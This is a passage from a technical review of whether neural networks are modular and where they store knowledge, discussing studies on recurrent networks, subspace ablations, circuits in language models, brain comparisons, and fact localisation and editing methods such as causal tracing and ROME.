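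Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, took up the suggestion with 15 related tasks. They divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and looked for *fixed points*, states in which a network's activity does not change. To remember a direction, the networks used a ring of fixed points, each representing a different direction. Driscoll and colleagues then gradually changed the input that specifies one memory task into the input for another. The ring shifted smoothly and never broke up, so they concluded that both tasks used the same ring. They call such a pattern a *dynamical motif*. A motif handles a subtask, such as remembering a direction, and several tasks can share it.

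In tanh networks, most neurons varied during most task periods, and no obvious clusters appeared. But the similarities between task periods followed a pattern like that in softplus networks, and trained networks matched each other better than they matched untrained ones. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the tanh networks had clusters too, "simply not aligned to unit axes". They argue that computations which might interfere with each other need perpendicular directions, and that separate neurons are the easiest way to provide them when activations can't be negative and training penalises high activity. This explanation is incomplete, because the 2019 networks with the non-negative version of tanh rarely formed many clusters either.

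Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether a network could recombine its motifs. They froze all the connections between neurons and trained only the input that specifies the task. The new task was to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. Networks that had learned one memory task and one opposite-direction task learned it about as quickly as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks with no opposite-direction experience learned it slowly or not at all. This is good evidence for reusable parts that doesn't depend on counting neurons. However, both this experiment and their ablations used softplus networks, so the tanh networks still needed to be tested separately.

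### Ablating subspaces in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues provided that test. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks from the 2019 set and compared two that have nothing obvious in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They first scored each neuron's preference as

*(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)*

where *V_A* and *V_B* are the variances of its activity during the two tasks. A score above 0.5 or below −0.5 means that the neuron varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other. In the softplus network 74% of neurons passed that mark, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

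The next step was to fit *Q* by training it together with two simple readouts, *f_A* and *f_B*, to minimise

*L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg*

*y_A* and *y_B* are the correct answers, *L_task* measures the error, and *L_reg* keeps *Q* within the limits of its level. The loss rewards each subspace for containing enough information to do its own task but does not penalise it for also containing information about the other task, so ablations are needed to test whether the two are separate.

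To score the ablations, Saha and colleagues define a *double dissociation index*:

*DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)*

*S₁* and *S₂* are the intended accuracy losses, each on the task whose subspace is missing. *C₁* and *C₂* are the collateral losses on the other task. The index uses the smaller intended loss and the larger collateral loss, so a network can't score well if only one ablation is selective.

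| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit scores come from grouping neurons by preference. A search for a better grouping in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08, so a poor choice of neurons didn't fully explain the low score. Rotation then revealed a separation that no grouping of neurons had shown.

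The index can't reach 1 in this task. An answer counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses are right a fifth of the time. If ablation reduces a network to guessing, the index can't go much above 0.75 or 0.8. The softplus network was therefore close to the maximum, while the tanh network showed real but incomplete separation.

Rotation wasn't enough for another task. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to watch moving coloured dots and report either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Unit and orthogonal maps gave scores near zero for every size of subspace from 2 to 50 dimensions. Linear maps did much better:

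| Part ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger average collateral loss is 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing is right half the time in this task, which limits the index to about 0.37. The motion and colour subspaces are therefore quite selective, but the last row of the table shows that both tasks also depend on activity outside them.

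### Content and style, grammar and meaning

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues rely mainly on retrieval, checking whether items that are close together in a subspace share the right property. They didn't test whether removing the subspace takes away an ability.

They fitted the maps for images using 800 photographs, each repainted in 800 artistic styles. Every image had a partner with the same content in a different style, and another with the same style but different content. For each subspace, training minimised

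*L = −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]*

where *s⁺* is the similarity between an image and its partner within that subspace, *sⱼ* is its similarity to another image, and *τ* is a constant that controls how heavily close rivals count. A low value means that the partner is much closer than the rivals. The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles.

Saha and colleagues made the language maps from 3,900 sentences with paraphrases. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, write sentences with the same grammar but different words, then tested the maps on 627 sentences from a brain-scanning study. The results below are for Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, and GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

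| Level | Style ratio, images | Content ratio, images | Grammar score, sentences | Meaning score, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

A style ratio of 16.1 means that an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style subspace included 16.1 times as many images of the same style as those in the content subspace. The content ratio is the equivalent measure for content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. The sentence scores use only the nearest neighbour. A grammar score of 0.95 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour had matching grammar only 5% as often in the meaning subspace as in the grammar subspace.

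These differences are large, but the style subspace still contains a lot of content. When Saha and colleagues looked only at the nearest image, it had the same content about 69% as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, even linear maps produced hardly any separation, with ratios mostly between 1.1 and 1.3.

The sentence test may also be easier than it sounds. In one published set of sentences with matching grammar, every sentence contains "through", "their" and "when", as in "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting". A subspace could group such sentences by these small words without representing their grammar in any deeper sense. Saha and colleagues found that sentences with matching grammar rarely had the same token at the same position, but their count misses a shared word if an earlier word takes up more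 tokens in one sentence than in the other. They acknowledge that paraphrases often share words too.

Another limitation of retrieval is that it doesn't show whether a network uses the information retrieved. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the motion and the one that best predicted the colour. These accounted for 77% and 76% of the variation, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks didn't depend on those directions to do the task.

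Even a complete record of a network's activity does not always show how its parts affect each other. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two small networks that produce exactly the same activity from the same starting state. One of them has an extra connection, from unit *y* to unit *x*. Disturbing *y* has a lasting effect on *x* in that network but no effect in the other, and this difference can be found only by intervening. Retrieval can therefore show that grammar and meaning lie in different directions, but not that GPT-2 XL processes them separately.

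### Predicting brain recordings

Saha and colleagues also used the subspaces to predict brain scans. In four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs, the style subspace better predicted activity in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex. The content subspace better predicted the higher areas that help people recognise objects. In people reading sentences, the meaning subspace predicted activity in the language network better than the grammar subspace did, but the language model's undivided activity predicted it best.

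V1 and V2 respond to texture and local detail, so the visual result helps check that the subspaces contain roughly what their labels suggest. It is weaker evidence that the brain has the same subspaces, because a subspace can predict a region's activity by carrying some of the same information. For language, earlier scans found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning within the language network, at least at the level of *voxels*, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. Saha and colleagues suggest that a separation might exist at another level, but better prediction by the meaning subspace doesn't show that it does.

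### Could a fitted map find modules anywhere?

A layer with hundreds of neurons allows a huge number of possible maps, and a training procedure that searches through them might find an apparent separation in almost any network. Testing on new examples, as Saha and colleagues did throughout, shows that a map hasn't merely memorised its training data, but not that the separation was hard to find.

This objection applies most strongly to the linear level. If one weighted sum of the neurons' activations gives *g*, another gives *m*, and neither sum is a multiple of the other, some invertible map will always put *g* and *m* on separate coordinates. The limit on stretching rules out extreme cases, though a few of the image maps still had condition numbers of around 10,000. Separating information in this way is therefore nearly automatic. Removing a subspace is much less certain to make a network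 lose one ability and keep another, so the ablations should count most as evidence.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls:

- **Overlapping tasks:** They tried to separate choosing the stronger stimulus from two variants of the same task, one with a delay and one with distracting stimuli. The best score across all the linear settings was 0.052.
- **Random maps:** In the ten motion-and-colour networks, maps with the same amount of stretching but random orientation scored 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.261 for the fitted maps.
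- **Shuffled answers:** Maps fitted to the same networks with the correct answers shuffled scored 0.010.
- **Random labels:** When they shuffled the content and style labels for Swin-Base, both ratios stayed close to 1.
- **Dependent properties:** They tried to separate the exact content of an image of a digit from the digit's category, which the content already determines. The method failed, as it should.

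The overlapping tasks are the most convincing control, because the fitting procedure was given real tasks and still found almost no separation. This result also fits Driscoll and colleagues' account, in which related tasks share motifs. Random maps are a weaker test, since a random direction among 256 dimensions is unlikely to matter much. Shuffling the answers and labels removes any real pattern, so the shuffled controls show that the procedure can't produce a separation from nothing, but not that real separations are rare.

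The fitting procedure is also somewhat biased towards the conclusion. Saha and colleagues saved each recurrent-network map at intervals and kept the version with the largest selective losses of accuracy. They also started the linear maps from the fitted rotations, so the linear level is unlikely to do much worse than the orthogonal one. Both choices could inflate the scores, but neither explains how a tanh network could lose one ability and keep the other on new trials.

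Saha and colleagues don't report a control with untrained networks. This matters little for the recurrent networks, because an untrained one has no abilities to lose, but more for image models. Even an untrained image model preserves much of a picture's colour and shape, so a fitted map might separate style from content there too. An ablation that Saha and colleagues suggest would help to settle the question. It would remove the content subspace from an image model and test whether the model becomes worse at recognising objects but can still judge textures.

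## The view that trained networks are only weakly modular and not organised like the human brain

Sceptics accept that some parts of a trained network matter more for one task than for another, but they question whether those parts resemble the brain's modules. The brain's language network is usually thought to support both grammar and vocabulary. A model made of many small parts, each doing a distinct job but none covering a whole ability, would be organised differently.

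### Linking skills to blocks of weights

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for psychologists' categories of skills in three models based on Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. They took 53 skills from the research literature and sorted them into four groups: memory and attention, executive function (such as planning and reasoning), language, and social cognition.

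To connect the skills to the models, they used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They had ChatGPT 3.5 choose the skills that each question requires, for up to 100 questions per set. Then, for each set, they *pruned* the model, which means deleting the weights that seem to matter least for those questions, and recorded how much of each block survived. A block here is a single weight matrix, and each layer has seven of them, four in the attention half and three in the MLP half. The importance of block *k* for question set *j* is

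*I_jk = (1 − |Δacc_j|) × (share of block k's weights that survive)*

where *Δacc_j* is the change in accuracy that pruning causes. To link a skill to a block, the researchers multiplied this importance by the number of questions in the set that need the skill, and added up the results over all 174 sets. Two skills then have a strong link if they depend on the same blocks, and two blocks have a strong link if they serve the same skills. Finally, an algorithm called Louvain looked for *communities*, groups whose members have stronger links with each other than chance would produce.

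The communities of skills matched the psychologists' four groups no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 however much of the model the researchers pruned, whereas Han and colleagues' tasks scored 0.78 on the same index. The communities of blocks differed in their mixture of skills, so the blocks aren't interchangeable, but each community's mixture cut across the four groups.

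Bhandari and colleagues also measured how far each block's links reach beyond its own community, with a *participation coefficient*:

*Pᵢ = 1 − Σₛ (kᵢₛ / kᵢ)²*

Here *kᵢ* is the number of links of block *i*, and *kᵢₛ* is the number of those links that go to community *s*. A block with links only inside its own community scores 0, and one with links spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75. Most blocks scored between 0.6 and 1.0, which suggests that the communities are far from self-contained.

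The weakest step is probably the labelling. ChatGPT's labels for the skills a question requires are poor evidence of how Llama 2 answers it, and some of the skills, such as echoic memory (brief memory for sounds), hardly apply to a written test. Summing over so many question sets also tends to make the skills' profiles similar. This produced so many links that Bhandari and colleagues had to remove some before analysing the network, so some of the remaining links between communities may come from the method.

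### Training only the matching blocks

If a community of blocks holds certain skills, training those blocks further should be a good way to improve those skills. Bhandari and colleagues matched each community with question sets that need a similar mix of skills. They then fine-tuned the models on those sets, training only the matching blocks, an equal number of random blocks, or all the blocks.

Training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy in all three models. Training the matching blocks changed the weights most, but did not give significantly higher accuracy than training random blocks. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models adapt broadly and that developers gain little by choosing which blocks to train according to skill.

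The practical advice seems sound for models like these, but the experiment is weaker evidence about modules. The "random" blocks were not very random, because the researchers replaced each matching block with one of the same type one or two layers away. If a skill occupied a stretch of neighbouring layers, both sets of blocks could easily fall inside it. Training the whole network also adjusts many more weights, so it might well do best even if the network were highly modular. Fine-tuning shows where a model can learn to do better on a task, which needn't be where it already performs that task.

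### The comparison with birds and small mammals

Bhandari and colleagues compare language models with several kinds of nervous system. In their account, an octopus has parts that can carry out tasks on their own, while the human brain has specialised communities with a few links between them. The brains of birds and small mammals also have specialised parts, but these depend on extensive exchange between regions. They place language models closest to birds and small mammals, because the models' communities have many links between them and because restricting training to one community brings no benefit.

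They claim only a partial resemblance, and even that is hard to assess because they didn't analyse any animal's brain for the comparison. A link between regions of a bird's brain is a physical connection, whereas a link between two of their blocks means that both blocks tend to survive pruning for similar questions. The numbers of these two kinds of link are therefore not obviously comparable. The fine-tuning result has no counterpart in animals, because nobody has taught a crow something new while holding most of its brain fixed.

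### Grammar tasks that share few connections

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) make a stronger sceptical case in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, because they located each ability by intervening in the model. Their study, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, covers five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

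It uses a distinction that Kyle Mahowald and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Formal* competence means getting the form of language right, which in people is the job of the language network. *Functional* competence means using language to achieve something, and it draws on other abilities such as reasoning and world knowledge. Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks of each kind:

- **Formal:** making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", judging whether "ever" can appear in a sentence, naming the category that roses belong to, and giving an invented word its plural.
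- **Functional:** working out who received a bottle of water, tracking which object is in which box, recalling an object's colour, choosing a year later than 1842, and naming a country's capital.

For each task, they looked for a circuit by ranking the connections between attention heads and MLP layers by estimated effect. They kept just enough of the top-ranked connections to restore 85% of the model's normal preference for the right answer when all the others carried activity from an altered prompt. The circuit for verb agreement needed 0.7% of a model's connections on average, and the one for recalling colours needed 3%.

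They then compared the circuits by overlap, measured as the Jaccard index of their connections, and by *cross-task faithfulness*. The latter is the share of the normal preference on one task that the other task's circuit can restore.

| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

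An overlap of 0.11 is well above chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of the connections would overlap by about 0.01. But the circuits for formal tasks overlap barely more with each other than with those for functional tasks. This is the main problem for the idea of a language module, because low overlap between grammar and reasoning is weak evidence for such a module if two grammar tasks also have low overlap. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap, the groups didn't match the division between formal and functional tasks.

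To check whether the overlap arises only because the functional tasks are also in words, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for arithmetic in symbols and for repeating the last of four random tokens, neither of which requires grammar. These circuits still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. Part of the overlap is a "backbone" of MLP layers that appears in every circuit and runs the full depth of the model. Excluding it at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

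However, formal circuits have higher cross-task faithfulness on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and grouping the tasks by these scores puts all five formal tasks together. The division between formal and functional tasks became clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components, or from the individual numbers in the components' outputs, rather than from connections. They regard faithfulness as a fair measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most.

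However, a typical formal circuit restores only about a tenth of the normal preference on another formal task, so even on this measure the formal tasks are related but don't form a single system. The sample is also small, with five tasks of each kind, and it includes no social reasoning because the models were poor at it.

Hanna and colleagues raise another objection to the language network that AlKhamissi and colleagues reported. A few units in a model have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A localiser that looks for large differences in activity may pick out these units, and setting them to zero could ruin the model's output whatever their function. This is a serious worry, but these units may not explain the whole result. One might expect localisers for arithmetic and theory of mind to pick them out too, yet Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the units those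 localisers identified did no more harm than removing random ones.

### Whether networks reuse their parts

*Are neural nets modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) had earlier raised a similar doubt about related tasks. The study held a trained network's weights fixed and trained a *mask*, which marks each weight as kept or deleted, to keep as few weights as possible while the network still performed a chosen function. This revealed weights that specialised in particular functions, but the networks generally failed to reuse the same part when a function came up in more than one place.

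For example, a network that has to add two separate pairs of numbers could learn one adder and use it for both. If it learns two adders instead, it has specialised parts but isn't modular in the way an engineer would want, and improving one adder doesn't improve the other. Masks also have a weakness, because deleting weights can push a network's activity outside its normal range. Researchers who intervene on activations can avoid this by substituting values from another input, but Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent for weights.

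Later work shows that some networks do reuse parts. Driscoll and colleagues' small recurrent networks used the same ring of states for several memory tasks. In language models, reuse seems to vary across grammatical phenomena. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a shared and highly localised mechanism, in the early to middle layers, for filler-gap dependencies, in which a word belongs to a gap later in the sentence, as "what" does in "What did Ana buy?". The study found no such unified mechanism for words like "ever" and "any", which fit only certain kinds of sentence, such as negatives and questions. A model may therefore have several grammatical modules but no single module for grammar as a whole.

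### Attention heads that resemble brain signals

Another argument for brain-like organisation comes from matching a model's activity to brain recordings. If part of a model responds to a task much as a person's brain does, the two may be doing the same thing. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best-matching attention heads are also the ones the model needs for the task. The study covered 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families.

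The human data came from an experiment in which people saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the missing eighth, in this case B. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) while a camera tracked where people looked. Pinier and colleagues averaged the activity at the front of the head during the 600 milliseconds after the eyes settled on each icon. There were eight patterns, and the researchers calculated how much the average signal differed between each pair:

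*D_pq = 1 − r(e_p, e_q)*

where *e_p* and *e_q* are the signals for patterns *p* and *q*, and *r* is their correlation. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples. Each head's output provides a table of differences like the human one, and the head's *brain score* is the correlation between the two tables. A head scores highly if it treats as similar the patterns that produced similar signals in people.

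The researchers also scored each head by its contribution to the answer. They scrambled the patterns in a prompt, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The highest-scoring heads are called *function-vector heads*. The researchers used a separate *concept score* to identify heads that represent a pattern the same way in English words, German words or symbols.

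The brain scores had almost no relation to the heads' contributions. The correlation averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. Pinier and colleagues then removed heads in order of each score and compared the effect with removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
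| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-like heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 2.4% of attention heads with the highest function-vector scores reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing.

The comparison with function-vector heads is slightly biased against the brain-like heads, because the function-vector score selects heads for their effect on this same task. Random removal is the more informative baseline, and removing brain-like heads did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. So a head's resemblance to the brain signal is somewhat informative about how much the model's performance depends on it, but not very.

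Attention heads can resemble human gaze without being especially important to a model's accuracy. What Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads attend to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, and in every model their attention correlated with people's gaze patterns (0.37 on average). Yet removing them was usually *less* harmful than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-70B was still 63.5% accurate without 800 novelty heads, but typically less than 50% accurate without 800 random heads. In five of the eight patterns the odd symbol is also the right answer, so it isn't clear whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they had solved the puzzle.

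The human data are limited to one averaged signal and 28 pairs of patterns. The signal may reflect how people inspect the icons or how hard they find a pattern, as well as their reasoning. Some heads may appear unimportant only because other heads can do the same job. The result weakens the inference from similar activity to similar computation, but it doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, who compared which tasks share neurons and did not use brain recordings to select those neurons.

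### Larger models, finer units and causal tests

Model size may partly explain why some studies find modules and others don't, since the sceptical studies mostly used small models. Hanna and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because finding circuits in anything larger took too much memory and computing power, while Han and colleagues, who found modules, used models with 24 to 123 billion. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, however, because Kisako and colleagues separated arithmetic from language in models no bigger than Hanna's.

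A better reply, especially to Bhandari and colleagues, is that the units studied are large. Each of their blocks contains millions of weights. Suppose a skill depended on one neuron in every thousand, the proportion that Han and colleagues examined. Even if pruning for that skill kept all of those neurons and pruning for another skill removed them, the share of an MLP block that survived would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A method that records only this share could easily miss the module.

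Finer selection may also explain part of the disagreement with Hanna and colleagues. Overlap between related tasks is similar in the two studies, at 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain in Han's and 15% for two formal tasks in Hanna's. The results differ more for unrelated tasks, which overlap by 3.0% in Han's study and 11% in Hanna's. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of neurons, and when they kept 5%, the overlap between unrelated tasks rose to 10.2%. Neurons and connections aren't directly comparable, but both studies suggest that tasks share more when less important parts are included.

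The third reply comes from causal tests. It is stronger against Bhandari than against Hanna, whose circuits also rest on interventions. Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons used for one language task and found that accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4 points, so those tasks need some of the same neurons. Hanna and colleagues left only one task's circuit intact and found that it was rarely enough for another task. Both results could hold in the same model if related tasks share a few essential parts and each also depends on parts of its own. Damage could then affect language and reasoning separately, even though the model has no single language network of the kind neuroscientists describe in people.

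## The view that facts and memorised examples are stored in particular places

Where a network stores knowledge is a separate question from how it divides its work, because a network could do grammar and arithmetic in different neurons and still spread every fact over most of its weights. Researchers who think stored knowledge has a location usually place facts in the MLP layers and memorised exceptions in a few scattered neurons. Most of the original evidence dates from 2020 to 2024 and comes from models that are small by current standards.

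The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers disturb part of the network and check whether it can still recall a fact or memorised example. If it can't, that part matters for recall, but the information may be stored elsewhere. In the second, they change some weights and check whether the network gives a new answer. If it does, a fact can be written in those weights, but this doesn't prove that training stored the original fact there.

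### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP layer has almost the same formula as a *key-value memory*, a kind of lookup table. Leaving out the bias terms, the formula is

*FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V*

where *x* is the vector at one token position. This is the calculation from the opening section with new names. Neuron *i*'s input weights *wᵢ* are its key (a row of *K*), the vector *vᵢ* that it writes is its value (a row of *V*), and its activation is the coefficient of that value.

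Suppose a layer has three neurons, *x* is (2, 0.5), and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero:

| Neuron | Key | Match with *x* | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) |

The output is 2 × (0, 3) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2, 6). This is mostly the value of neuron 1, whose key matches best, plus some of neuron 2's value. An MLP layer therefore blends values, unlike an ordinary lookup table, which returns a single entry.

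To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the texts often shared wording, such as the last word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

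The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that actually followed in the key's top example. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, and matched at most 3.5% of the time in the upper ones. That is thousands of times better than chance, but so low a rate means that few neurons follow a simple rule such as "after this pattern, predict this word". A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. The study is good evidence that neurons detect patterns, but it gives little reason to think that one neuron stores one fact.

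### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin":

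*Attr = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα*

where *w̄* is the neuron's normal activation, *P* is the probability of the right answer, and *α* runs from 0 to 1. A neuron might score highly only because it helps with the grammar of one particular sentence. To filter out such neurons, the researchers tested each fact in several wordings and kept the neurons that scored highly in most of them.

This left an average of 4.13 *knowledge neurons* per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off for each kind of fact until the average fell between two and five. The lack of overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09.

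Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero in BERT lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had hardly any effect. The knowledge neurons therefore matter for recall, but most of the probability remained without them, so other parts of the network must support the fact too.

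Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the values of about four knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and never did when they changed random neurons instead. Changing a few neurons is therefore sometimes enough to rewrite a fact.

They also had some success in erasing whole categories of facts. Zeroing the values of the 20 neurons that most often supported facts about birthplaces roughly doubled BERT's *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) on such facts and raised it by only 1% on other facts. Erasing work locations affected other facts more, raising perplexity on them by 10%.

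### Tracing a fact through the network

Dai and colleagues examined only the neurons at the blank, where BERT gives its answer, and found most knowledge neurons in the top layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every position in the prompt with a method called *causal tracing*. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

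1. Run the model normally, and record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Run the model with the same noise again, but restore one activation to its normal value. Let the rest of the network continue and see how far the probability recovers.

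The *indirect effect* of the restored activation is

*IE = P_restored − P_corrupted*

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, or half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The best single restoration in the middle layers, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restorations in the late layers at the end of the prompt also helped, unsurprisingly, since the answer emerges there, but the earlier site was a new finding. At the end of "Space Needle" the model hasn't yet processed "is in downtown", so it seems to retrieve information about the building before the prompt specifies which piece is needed.

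At this early site, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. The researchers also restored the vectors while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so their contribution must depend on the MLP layers after them. Holding the attention outputs fixed caused no such change.

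These results led Meng and colleagues to propose that the middle MLP layers take in a subject's name and add what the model knows about it, and that attention later copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well, so they weren't claiming that each fact has a single location.

### Writing a fact into one layer

Tracing shows that activity at the early site matters for recall. To test whether the weights there could store a fact, Meng and colleagues developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which changes the second weight matrix of one MLP layer. They treat this matrix, *W*, as a memory that maps a key *k* to a value *v = Wk*. Unlike in Geva's account, the key is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, so a fact corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity rather than to a single neuron.

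Suppose we want the model to put the Space Needle in Paris. ROME finds the key *k\** by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its other predictions about the Space Needle much as they were. The new matrix is

*Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ*, where *Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)*

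The difference *v\* − Wk\** is the gap between the desired output and the current one. *C* describes the keys that other text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. The change has *rank one* because all of its rows are multiples of the same vector.

For a two-dimensional example, let *W* have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that it returns every key unchanged. The key *k\** is (1, 1), so the layer currently returns (1, 1), and we want it to return (1, 3). The missing part is (0, 2). Suppose that other facts mostly use the first coordinate, so that *C* has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). The calculation goes as follows:

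- *C⁻¹k\** = (1/9, 1), and its product with *k\** is 1/9 + 1 = 10/9.
- *Λ* = (0, 2) ÷ 10/9 = (0, 1.8).
- The change to *W* has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 1.8), so *Ŵ* has the rows (1, 0) and (0.2, 2.8).
- *Ŵk\** = (1, 0.2 + 2.8) = (1, 3), as required.

Another fact with the key (1, 0) should still return (1, 0), but now returns (1, 0.2). If we had ignored *C*, the change would have had the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other fact would have returned (1, 1), an error five times as large. Using *C* shifts the change towards directions that other facts seldom use, which reduces the interference but does not eliminate it.

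Meng and colleagues tested ROME with false facts that the model initially thought unlikely, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it in other wordings | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
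| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

(A model "prefers" the new answer if it gives it a higher probability than the old one.)

Fine-tuning also inserted the new facts but damaged many similar ones. The knowledge-neuron method hardly worked on this model. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which suggests that it had learned more than a single sentence. It didn't describe Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine.

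ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so altering both takes two edits. We'd expect this of a memory keyed by subject, though people don't normally hold beliefs this way.

Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. The edits worked best on the last token of the subject, and carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, close to the site found by tracing. They took this match as confirmation that facts are stored at that site. ROME shows that a fact can be written there, but not where the old fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing only very weakly predicts where edits succeed.

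### Memorised exceptions in image classifiers

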